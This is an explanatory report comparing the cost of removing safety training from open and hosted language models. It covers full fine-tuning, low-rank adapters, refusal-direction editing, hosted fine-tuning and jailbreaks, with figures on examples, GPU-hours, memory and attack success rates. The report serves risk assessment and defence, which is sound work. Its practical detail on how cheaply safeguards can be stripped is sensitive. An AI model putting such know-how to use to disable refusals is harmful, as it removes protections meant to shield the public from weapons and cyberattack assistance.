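# What It Costs to Remove Safety Training from Language Models, by Type of Access

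## Four kinds of access and the parts of the cost

Companies that build large language models usually train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Other people can undo that training or get around it. Since 2023, researchers have measured what this takes in dollars, processor time, training examples and queries. The dollar figures range from less than $1 to more than $10,000. They vary partly because developers protect their models to different degrees, but a good deal of the variation comes from the kind of access the attacker starts with, and some comes only from what each research team chose to count.

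### What travels with a downloaded model

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that turn an input into an output. Developers set these numbers in training. A long first stage on a very large body of text gives the model most of its knowledge, and shorter later stages shape how it answers people. Refusal training happens in the later stages, when the developer adjusts the weights until the model tends to decline harmful requests. Because refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model can do, there is no separate refusal component that a developer could hold back or lock. A copy of the weights therefore includes the refusal training, which anyone able to change the weights can alter.

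External safeguards include filters that screen prompts and replies, monitoring for misuse, and the account bans that follow. A provider runs them on its own servers, outside the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the model can trivially disable it. A downloaded model therefore comes with its refusal training but without the provider's other protections, and its new holder can rewrite that training.

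### Four kinds of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels at which a company can share a model, from complete secrecy to unrestricted release of weights, data and code. Three kinds of access matter most for the cost of removing safeguards: sending prompts, fine-tuning through the provider, and downloading the weights. The last splits in two, because what people can do with downloaded weights depends on their hardware.

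A user with full open weights can change any part of the model, for example through full-parameter fine-tuning (further training that may alter every weight) or by editing the weights directly without training. The developer sees none of this, since the model runs on machines the user owns or rents. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that a developer and the hosting sites can stop further downloads but cannot revoke the copies already made, which users can pass to one another. Bengio and colleagues still consider takedowns a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its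 open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Low-rank adapter training also starts from downloaded weights, so the developer again cannot see what the user does or withdraw the model. The user leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small added set, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA. This is a cheaper way to use the same access, but we treat it separately because someone who cannot afford to retrain every weight may well be able to afford an adapter. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how hardware requirements can shut people out of large models, even ones that anyone may legally download.

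In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model, keeps the tuned weights and serves the result. The customer can change the model's behaviour only through those examples and the options the provider offers. The provider can inspect the uploaded data before training and the prompts and replies afterwards. It can reject a dataset, delete the tuned model or close the account. It can also retire the underlying model for ordinary business reasons, and *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) lists this limited version stability as one difference from a downloaded model.

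Most people have inference-only access, which lets them send prompts and read replies. They cannot modify or copy the model, and the developer can cap the number of queries. *Structured access* (2022) sets out both controls. An attacker with this access can change only the wording of the prompt. A jailbreak is a method of prompting that gets the model to give an answer it would otherwise refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain instead of just one. The provider can watch for such prompts, ban the sender, and change the model or its filters, after which the jailbreak may stop working.

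### Six terms in a sum

One way to think about cost comes from Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They give the attacker a training budget, large enough to retrain an existing model and too small to build one from scratch. A defence has what they call weak resistance if it pushes the number of training steps that the attacker needs beyond that budget. Training steps are too narrow a measure for all four kinds of access, since a person with only a chat window takes none. A wider sum looks like this:

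*cost of removal = examples + computing + access fees + skill + checking + risk of being blocked*

Examples are the training requests and answers, which someone has to write, collect or clean. Computing is the number of GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour) multiplied by the rental price. Access fees are what a provider charges for training or for queries. Skill is the time of someone with the relevant expertise. Checking means sending test requests to the altered or jailbroken model and judging the replies. The last term is an expected loss: the chance of being blocked multiplied by what a block would cost in wasted fees, a lost account and starting over.

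| Term | Full open weights | Low-rank adapter | Hosted fine-tuning | Inference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Low if public data will do | Low if public data will do | Low, but the provider may screen them | Near zero |
| Computing | Main cash cost | Smaller cash cost | Near zero, inside the fee | Near zero unless helper models write the prompts |
| Access fees | Near zero | Near zero | Main cash cost | Main cash cost |
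| Skill | Some | Some | Little | Varies widely |
| Checking | Computing and labour | Computing and labour | Fees and labour | Often a large share |
| Risk of being blocked | Near zero | Near zero | Real | Real, and returns with each use |

The computing part of the cost is small by the standards of the field. In the runs that *Token Buncher* (2025) compares, removing refusals from a small model of an older generation took between 0.38 and 1.83 GPU-hours. Someone could also build an unrestricted model by training a raw model to follow instructions, but this took between 500 and 2,560 GPU-hours for models of similar or somewhat larger size. An attacker who has the weights of a safety-trained model therefore has little reason to start from a raw one.

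Skill is harder to express in money, and most published cost figures leave it out. A hosted service supplies the machines and the training code, so a customer needs to learn only a few basic commands, according to *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. Users of downloaded weights have to arrange both themselves. Bengio and colleagues say that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and they worry mainly about highly motivated users.

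Part of the cost of a reliable jailbreak is testing it, because a jailbreak that works once may fail the next time. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that a universal jailbreak in the chemical domain for xAI's model Grok 4.5 costs $102 if the attacker first screens candidates on a few requests, and $719 if every candidate gets the full test. Both estimates use the same model and pool of jailbreaks, so the difference comes entirely from the testing plan.

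The sum so far covers removal itself, which an attacker pays for once. Using the result costs something every time:

*total cost = cost of removal + (number of uses × cost of each use)*

With downloaded weights, the cost of each use is electricity or rented processors, and the developer has no influence on it. A customer of a hosted service keeps paying for each reply and still risks being blocked, because the provider sees the traffic. Inference-only access is worse for the attacker, because one update by the provider can make the jailbreak useless and bring back the whole first term of the cost. A $100 jailbreak that lasts a week is therefore worth less to an attacker than a $100 retraining that lasts for good.

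Sharing, however, reduces the cost, because a modified open-weight model is a file, and one person's work can serve everyone who downloads it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that someone has fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The cost of removal is close to zero for a user content with one of those models, whatever the first person spent.

### How researchers decide that an attack worked

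A cost figure means little without a measure of how well the attack worked. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers after an attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge" for whatever scores each reply, which may be a person, a simple search for refusal phrases, or another language model with written scoring instructions. They also point out that the term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the rate normally counts requests on which an attack succeeded at least once, not individual attempts.

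The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, two of them from 2023, with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a language model that also assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 4 (2.7%). The counts differ because some replies neither refused nor helped. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies selected for review only translated the request back into English. For the same total spending, the cost per success is 36 times higher under the last judge than under the first.

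Judges don't differ only in how strict they are, so readers can't simply adjust for strictness. A different attack in the same study, built on a fictional story, scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model. The cut-off for success also varies between published judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) keeps each judge's published cut-off and counts partly successful attacks as successes, whereas Nguyen and colleagues require a score above the midpoint of the scale.

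Judges also make plain mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how these feed into the reported rate for a single attempt per request:

*reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly passed × (1 − true rate))*

In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because its mix of missed successes and wrongly passed failures differs between them. FAR.AI checked its judge against human labels on 600 replies, and Timm and colleagues report that the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures. With those error rates, the formula would give a reported rate of 39% for a true rate of 50%.

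Another part of the cost is the number of tries. If a request has a chance *p* of getting a harmful answer on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one such answer in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is one in a hundred, 90 attempts bring it to about 60% and 392 attempts to 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examine. An earlier team had reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival method on a version of Llama 2, a 2023 model by Meta, but it had picked the best of 392 replies per request for its own method and allowed the rival only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each request 50 times to a smaller Llama 2, with fairly random sampling and no jailbreak, and reached 83%. Other researchers had reported 31% for the same model and questions after a single try, though with a different judge.

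Some test questions are not harmful. That last set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of its ten questions on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model can answer such questions without having any safety training removed, but its answers still raise the success rate.

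### Why headline prices are hard to compare

Early figures like these circulate without their conditions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the refusal training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues did something similar with about 100 examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) repeats the well-known figure of ten examples and less than $0.20 for an attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. All of these results are for models that developers have long since replaced.

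The $200 and 20-cent figures differ by a factor of a thousand, but they cover different things, so they don't show that hosted fine-tuning is a thousand times cheaper. The $200 is for computing on a model with 70 billion weights. The 20 cents is a fee for a very small amount of training. OpenAI charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, so 20 cents bought 25,000 tokens. The provider owned the machines and paid the engineers. *MAIAM* concludes that removal is far cheaper when weights are public, which seems to conflict with these two figures. The claim is easier to defend if one adds the risk of being blocked and the cost of later use, which neither figure includes.

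Even GPU-hours can be hard to compare. *Token Buncher* reports that training from scratch takes about 270 to 1,400 times as many GPU-hours as its own attacks, but the upper figure divides hours on an A100, an older processor, by hours on a much faster H200. The figures also cover only single runs. Rosati and colleagues recommend that people who test a defence try a wide range of training settings, which in practice means many runs for each one reported. A paper that reports only the successful run leaves out the failed ones, and usually the labour and data preparation as well.

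Studies also define success differently. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. In the framework of Rosati and colleagues, the defender sets the limit of acceptable harm and can set it anywhere. A 50% threshold and a 95% threshold may take very different amounts of work to reach, so two sound estimates for the same model can differ.

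*Fair ASR* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for prompting attacks, which is to give every method the same number of calls to the target model and report calls to the attacker's helper models separately. This makes sense where the provider meters and limits calls to the target. It helps much less with downloaded weights, because their holder can query the model as often as they like, paying only to run it.

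### One training run at two prices

Suppose someone retrains a small open-weight model and the successful run takes 1.5 GPU-hours, the figure *Token Buncher* reports for one of its seven-billion-weight models. All other inputs below are invented to show how the accounting works.

| Item | Basis | GPU rental alone | With data and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run | 1.5 GPU-hours at $3 (price invented) | $4.50 | $4.50 |
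| Failed runs | Four more of the same length (invented) | Left out | $18.00 |
| Examples | 10 hours of work at $40 (invented) | Left out | $400.00 |
| Automated testing | 300 requests after each of five runs, at 1 cent each (invented) | Left out | $15.00 |
| Human check of the judge | 5 hours of work at $40 (invented) | Left out | $200.00 |
| Total | | $4.50 | $637.50 |

The second price is about 142 times the first, though both produce the same model. Which price is more realistic depends on who is paying. A person who finds suitable examples online and tries a few questions by hand will pay something close to the first price and spend an evening on it. A research group that wants to publish a success rate will have to pay most of the second. If a developer found a defence that made every run ten times longer, the first price would rise tenfold, to $45, and the second would rise by about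 a third, to $840.

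## Full access to the weights: retraining and direct editing

Someone who has downloaded a model can remove its refusal training by full-parameter fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly. The usual form of direct editing is refusal-direction editing, often called abliteration, in which the user finds the internal signal associated with refusing and alters the weights to suppress it. Retraining came first, but directly edited models on the hosting site Hugging Face now outnumber those whose safeguards people removed by other methods. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News, attributes this finding to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

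### What each method needs

Fine-tuning works by example. The user supplies requests paired with the answers the model ought to give. The training software compares the model's output with each answer, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* writes the attacker's aim as a standard training problem:

*find the weights θ that minimise the average of L(M_θ(X), Y) over the harmful examples*

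Here X is a request, Y is the wanted answer, M_θ(X) is the model's output with weights θ, and L measures how far that output is from Y. Retraining needs examples because it works by minimising L over pairs of requests and wanted answers.

Retraining also needs a lot of memory. During training, the computer has to store the latest correction for every weight and, with the usual methods, running averages of past corrections and a more precise copy of the weight. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 bytes for running the model at ordinary precision.

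| Weights in the model | Memory to hold it | Memory to retrain every weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 112 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 208 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 1,120 GB |

A data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory can therefore run either of the two smaller models but cannot retrain them in the usual way. Some methods save memory but lose some speed or precision, and even with them, retraining a model takes much more memory than running it.

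Direct editing avoids most of this. As a model processes a request, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In many chat models, the point shifts in a particular direction when the model is about to refuse. Researchers estimate this refusal direction by comparing the model's internal numbers on harmful and harmless requests, then change the weights so that the layers can no longer produce the shift. The comparison uses only requests, so nobody has to write answers. The computer has to run the model and do some arithmetic on its weights, but it doesn't have to store a correction for each weight. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reports that the method requires a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single GPU.

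Rosati and colleagues measure an attacker's budget in training steps, which doesn't work for direct edits because they take none. They acknowledge that their framework leaves out model editing. Direct editing still takes some computing, mostly to search for the best edit. Automated software tries many versions and keeps the one that removes the most refusals while changing the model's other behaviour the least. Young allowed 100 such trials for each model and method.

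### A hundred examples in 2023

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that measured full-parameter fine-tuning as an attack. The researchers retrained eight chat models from five organisations, each with 7 or 13 billion weights, on 100 pairs of questions and answers, and reported using one GPU-hour of computing. The models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions before the attack, and to between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. The test questions covered illegal activity, hate speech and malware, which the researchers had kept out of the training examples, so the retraining had weakened refusals beyond the subjects it covered.

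Meta used about 100,000 examples to make its Llama 2 chat models safe, and the researchers undid that work with about 100. Retraining the version with 13 billion weights on 50 examples raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to 93%. The rate was 99.5% with 100 examples and 100% with 500. Keeping harmful training data scarce would not have helped much, since 50 examples produced most of the effect. Although the training data were all in English, the same retrained model gave harmful answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

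The single GPU-hour is a fair measure of the computing used, but the work also required access to a large machine. Yang and colleagues used one with eight 80 GB processors, or 640 GB in total. With all eight running at once, a GPU-hour takes less than eight minutes, but the user still has to own or rent the machine. The team left Meta's largest model for future work because of hardware limits, which is consistent with the table above, since retraining 70 billion weights in the usual way takes more than 640 GB. The examples cost little because existing language models wrote them and the team checked the final 100 by hand. The paper gives no dollar figure, but at typical prices per GPU-hour the successful run would have cost a few dollars.

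Their evaluation was careful for its time. Software filtered out the plain refusals and people checked the rest, and two annotators rated 94% of the replies from the retrained Llama 2 as very or extremely harmful. These ratings didn't measure how useful the replies were, though. In one of the paper's examples, the retrained model answers a request for illegal ways to make money by naming theft and drug dealing, which most readers would not need a language model to think of.

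All eight models are long obsolete, but the later runs in *Token Buncher* show that the processor time for small models has stayed roughly the same.

### A single direction in 2024

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that users could often skip the retraining. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found a single direction in each model's internal numbers that governed refusal. According to Young's summary, adding this direction made a model refuse, and removing it suppressed refusal. Together, these results showed that the direction caused refusal rather than just accompanying it. Arditi and colleagues then built the removal into the weights, so that anyone who ran the edited file got a model that seldom refused. They reported little effect on its other abilities.

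The largest of these models had more than five times as many weights as the largest in the 2023 study, which is expected given the memory figures above.

How well such an edit works depends on the model and on how many versions the user tries. Young cites a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, in which the best of 96 edits to a single layer reached an attack success rate of 99% on the original model and 79% to 98% on copies that developers had hardened against fine-tuning. The user only has to run this search once, because they keep the best edit, whereas the best-of-392 sampling that inflated one jailbreak result would have to be repeated for every question.

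Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals based on safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals based on a missing ability or an unclear request. Adding any of these directions to a model had much the same effect, however, which the paper explains by a shared core of refusal signals with additional signals for each kind. When the researchers removed directions instead, several components of refusal remained.

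The shared core helps explain why a crude edit that removes only one direction eliminates so many refusals. The leftover components help explain why that edit may miss some refusals, and why some newer methods remove several directions at once. The evidence is still mixed, because Young also cites work in which safety refusals behaved as if one direction controlled them.

### Ten minutes, and 85 hours

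By 2026 free software had automated the whole edit, including the search. The Financial Times used one such tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The edited model answered questions the original had refused, including one about a poison. The article gives no success rate and does not describe the computer. The downloadable version of Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, too many for a home computer's graphics card at ordinary precision, so the reporters presumably used a compressed copy or a rented machine.

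The skill required has fallen most. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safety training used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. That is surely true of small models, but a $400 laptop doesn't have enough memory for a large one. According to WXXI News, the tool needs only a short instruction from the user and can finish in a few minutes.

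The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models since its release in 2025, and that those models had 13 million downloads. He also said that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The article offers no independent check of these claims. NPR counted over 6,000 directly edited models listed on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. Its count includes models made with any tool.

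Neither count measures how many different models people have edited or how many people use the results, because one popular model can account for many listings and one user can download a dozen. The tenfold growth is still hard to dismiss. Hadley (2026), director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports in *Guardrails Under Test* that pilot tests for terrorist misuse found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on directly edited models. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

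According to AI-Radar's *Introduction to LLM Abliteration Techniques*, a 2026 test used 85 GPU-hours to compare Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with five versions that other people had already edited. That is roughly 500 times the ten-minute figure from the Financial Times, but the time went into running a range of benchmarks, not removing safety training. The test ran on a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, with the models compressed to a quarter of their usual precision. If the six models took equal time, each needed about 14 hours.

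The 85 hours therefore count as checking time. Thoroughly comparing an edited model with its original can take far longer than the edit. A user who only wants answers to forbidden questions will skip this comparison and will not know what else the edit changed.

### Are newer models harder to edit?

If developers have improved refusal training, direct edits should work less well on recent models. Some people who make these edits say this has happened. A newer method adjusts the weights until the model treats harmful requests much as it treats harmless ones, without using a refusal direction. Its developer claims that the older method, which does use one, often fails on the latest releases.

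Young tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. Two pairs came from Alibaba's Qwen family and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. The models in four of the pairs had between 22 and 32 billion weights each, and those in the fifth had 7 and 4 billion. Every model got the same search budget and the same limit on how much the edit could change its output. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited model still refused.

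The newer model in a pair was not always more resistant to editing. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. After the newer method, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Only one of these differences, the increase for OLMo under direction-based edits, exceeded the variation between repeated runs under both of Young's statistical models. In the Gemma pair, the apparent gain in resistance came from a set of requests for malicious code, and it reversed on the public test sets. One edit made Gemma 4 31B refuse more often than it had before the edit.

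The results support neither the claim that new models resist editing nor the claim that nothing has changed. Young measured how much refusal remained after 100 trials, but an attacker can run more. A model that keeps 37 points more refusal after 100 trials takes more effort to edit, but Young didn't measure how much more. Young also ran the newer method only once per model, and some of the verdicts changed when Young altered the limit on how much the model's output could be disturbed.

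Users who rely on the software's own score may also misjudge how often the resulting model still refuses. These tools usually count refusals by searching short replies for typical phrases. In an informal comparison that Young cites, such a search found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33. In Young's own figures, the two methods agreed on average across models but differed by about 7 points on any given model.

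When a newer model does resist the edit, its training may have spread refusal over more of the network. Alternatively, its layers may be arranged so that part of the suppressed signal still gets through, or later layers may compensate for what the edit removed. Young did not measure which explanation applied, and only the first would be a success for safety training.

### Size and design

An earlier comparison of 24 open models, which Young cites, found that how easily a direct edit worked varied between models, but not according to their size. The best predictors were the developer's safety training method and the model's architecture.

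Very large models do cause practical problems, as work on Kimi K2.5 illustrates. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released this mixture-of-experts model in early 2026, with about a trillion weights. Much of the network consists of 384 separate blocks, called experts, and each step uses only eight of them, plus one that is always on. An edit or measurement that assumes the whole network is active will therefore miss most of it at any step. The experts also come in a compressed format, which makes their weights slower and more awkward to alter.

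Soon after this model's release, a newcomer to AI safety research tried the least demanding kind of internal change, which shifts the model's internal numbers along a chosen direction while it runs and leaves the weights as they are. This cut politically slanted replies in the model's English answers about China from about half to 7%, but it was much less effective against refusals. Both attempts used the same model and techniques, so the model's size can't fully explain the difference. The experimenter guessed that the slant had a single source in training while refusal had many, which would fit the evidence for several refusal components. The weak result against refusals doesn't show that the model is well defended. The same person got it to answer harmful test questions by other means, and a separate team removed most of its refusals by fine-tuning for under $500, according to Nexairi's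 *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*.

This experiment cost $650 in rented processors. Its author estimated that a second attempt would cost at most $150, because the code was written and the mistakes already made. Just running the model took five H200 processors, at a total of $18 an hour. The author also judged that the automated software of the time could not edit K2.5 without real work, and noted that the largest directly edited models then on Hugging Face were about a fifth of K2.5's size and still refused roughly 30 of 100 test requests. This is one person's informal account, but it suggests that the ten-minute figure, which comes from a much smaller model of a conventional design, understates the work needed for a model like K2.5.

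K2.5 is no longer Moonshot's largest open model. The company published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and the news site Forkast reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and a download size of about 1.56 TB. Loading it takes at least 12 H200 processors, which hold 141 GB each and would cost about $43 an hour in total at the hourly price paid for K2.5. Retraining every weight at 16 bytes each would take about 45 TB of memory, or some 320 of the same processors at more than $1,100 an hour, not counting the networking and engineers that a cluster of that size needs. Full-parameter fine-tuning at this scale is therefore too expensive for most people, though many could still afford an afternoon of direct editing.

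## Training a small adapter instead of the whole model

Training a low-rank adapter takes less memory than full-parameter fine-tuning, mainly because it doesn't store a correction for every weight. Researchers at Microsoft published the method in 2021 as a way to adapt GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, to many tasks without storing a full copy for each. People use adapters to remove refusal training, as they do for other fine-tuning, because training one takes less hardware and produces a small file.

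### The frozen matrix and the added product

A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Each matrix W takes in a list of numbers x and turns it into another list, Wx. Full-parameter fine-tuning changes the entries of W itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze W and add a second term:

*output = Wx + BAx*

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their product BA has the same dimensions as W, so it can be added to W. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly like the original until training changes B.

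The saving comes from how few numbers it takes to specify BA. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2, 0) by the row (4, 5, 6) gives a table with the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (0, 0, 0), so six numbers specify all nine entries. The limitation is that every row of the table is a multiple of (4, 5, 6), which means the table has rank 1. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the product has rank at most 16, and each of its rows is a combination of the 16 rows of A.

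For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, a realistic size for a large model, the sums are:

- full matrix: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 weights
- B: 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 weights
- A: 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 weights
- adapter in total: 262,144 weights, or 1/256 of the full matrix

The fraction of weights trained can be even smaller for a whole model, since the user may choose a lower rank or leave some matrices without an adapter. One configuration in *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of models for financial text, trains 22.28 million weights for a Llama 3 model of 70.56 billion, or about 0.03%.

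A small adapter can undo months of safety training partly because the change required is simple. If one direction in the model's internal numbers carries most of the refusal signal, then subtracting that direction from a matrix is a rank-1 change, and a rank-16 adapter can make more complex changes than that. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, makes a more general argument about capacity. It cites earlier work in which networks stored up to about 2 bits of information per weight, and estimates that ordinary training text contains roughly 1 bit per token. At those rates, an adapter with 22.28 million weights could hold about 45 million bits, while 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, at an assumed 300 tokens each, contain about 1.5 million. The 2-bit figure is an upper limit from artificial data, so the 30-to-1 margin is only a rough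 guide, but it would have to be about 30 times too high before capacity became a problem.

The company's experiments on harmless data are consistent with this. With small and medium datasets, adapters learned as much from each example as full-parameter fine-tuning did and ended at the same level. They fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter to absorb. Among the studies below that report a size, the largest set of attack examples has about 18,000 pairs, or 5.4 million bits by the same calculation, far below 45 million.

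### Where the memory goes

Training an adapter avoids most of the memory needed for gradients and optimizer states, but the computer still has to load the frozen weights because every training step runs the whole model. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of its 175 billion weights at 2 bytes each. To reduce memory further, the user has to store the frozen weights in less space.

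In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues stored each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, and added a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. The software converts blocks back to 16 bits for calculations, and the adapter stays at 16 bits. In their tests, models trained this way did as well as models trained at ordinary precision.

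A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) gives practical requirements of 70 to 80 GB at 8 bits and at least 35 GB at 4 bits. *FinLoRA* lists higher figures at 4 bits, with 37.9 GB to store a model of that size and 42.8 GB to train an adapter on it. *ModuLoRA* (2023) used 2 bits per weight, which made it possible to fine-tune a slightly smaller model on a 24 GB gaming card.

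| Method | Weights in the model | Memory | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain every weight | 65 billion | Over 780 GB | Dettmers and colleagues |
| Adapter, frozen weights uncompressed | 65 billion | 360 GB | *ModuLoRA* |
| Adapter, frozen weights at 8 bits | 70 billion | 70 to 80 GB | Lermen and colleagues |
| Adapter, frozen weights at 4 bits | 65 billion | 37 GB | *ModuLoRA* |
| Adapter, frozen weights at 2 bits | 65 billion | 22 GB | *ModuLoRA* |

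These measurements come from different set-ups, and the ones from *ModuLoRA* used very short texts, one at a time, which keeps memory use low. Still, the adapter alone roughly halves the memory required, while compressing the weights to 4 bits divides it by ten. The low-rank method therefore deserves somewhat less credit than some accounts give it for fitting large models on one processor.

The same is true of models small enough to run at home. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion weights takes 27.5 GiB of memory at 16 bits, which is too much for a 24 GB card even before training begins. Compression reduces this to between 9 and 11 GiB.

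Training an adapter reduces processor time much less than memory. Thinking Machines counts 3N² multiplications for a full training pass on a square matrix with N rows: N² to run the matrix forwards, N² to pass the error back through it and N² to work out the corrections to the matrix's weights. An adapter of rank r skips the last N² and adds 6Nr for its own two matrices. With N = 8,192 and r = 16, that is 135.0 million multiplications instead of 201.3 million, or 67%. An attacker who already owns a large cluster would therefore save only about a third of the computing per pass. The method matters most to someone who lacks the memory to load the full training job.

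### One processor and $200

Yang and colleagues had lacked the hardware to retrain the largest Llama 2 chat model. Within weeks of their study, Lermen and colleagues, a small team connected with Palisade Research, removed that model's refusals using an adapter, 8-bit weights and a single GPU. They spent less than $200 in total on renting the GPU and generating training examples with another language model.

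They wrote their own test of 783 harmful requests in seven categories, including hacking, harassment and misinformation. The original model refused 744 of them (95%), while the altered model refused 5 (0.6%). Adding an eighth category, copyright, which the team had left out of the training examples, brought the test to 886 requests, of which the altered model refused 1.9%. A person read all of those replies to catch refusals that a search for typical phrases had missed, and the team reported the higher count.

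On an older public test, the altered model refused 5 of 520 requests. The test is less informative than its size suggests, because Lermen and colleagues found that 24 of the requests were slight variations on one question about making a bomb. To see whether the training was worthwhile, they also tried a simple jailbreak prompt on the original Llama 2 models. Those models still refused between 35% and 55% of the requests, so the prompt was less effective than the training.

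The altered model scored one percentage point higher on each of two general tests of knowledge and common sense, a difference too small to show anything except that the training did no visible damage. Neither these scores nor the refusal rate shows whether the harmful answers were correct. The team kept its weights, data and exact method private, and concluded that developers should evaluate the risk of fine-tuning before they release a model.

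Llama 2 is now several generations old, but the result still matters because it was the first widely cited price for removing safety training from a model that was the most capable of its kind when Meta released it, and because the $200 included the training examples, which most later prices leave out.

### Fifty cents, or nothing

Less than a year later, Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, also from Palisade Research, repeated the exercise on Meta's next generation. The price had dropped to pocket change:

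| Model | Hardware | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | One A100 | 5 minutes | Under $0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | One A100 | 45 minutes | Under $2.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | A T4, a weaker processor, on a free online service | 30 minutes | $0 |

Two other methods, including refusal-direction editing, cut the time to one minute for the small model and 30 minutes for the large one.

On a public set of harmful requests, the adapter raised the larger model's attack success rate from 7% to 96% for chemical and biological topics, from 39% to 100% for cybercrime and from 8% to 100% for harassment. The rate for copyright requests barely changed, going from 33% to 32%, because they are scored differently. For most topics the classifier counts any real attempt as a success, even malware that doesn't run, but for copyright the model has to reproduce the protected text, and training it to comply doesn't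 teach it a text it never memorised.

Volkov describes the loss of other abilities as minimal. That is fair for most of the tests, but the score on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to 68% for the small model and from 92% to 87% for the large one. These scores come from shortened versions of the test, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain, though the score fell for both models.

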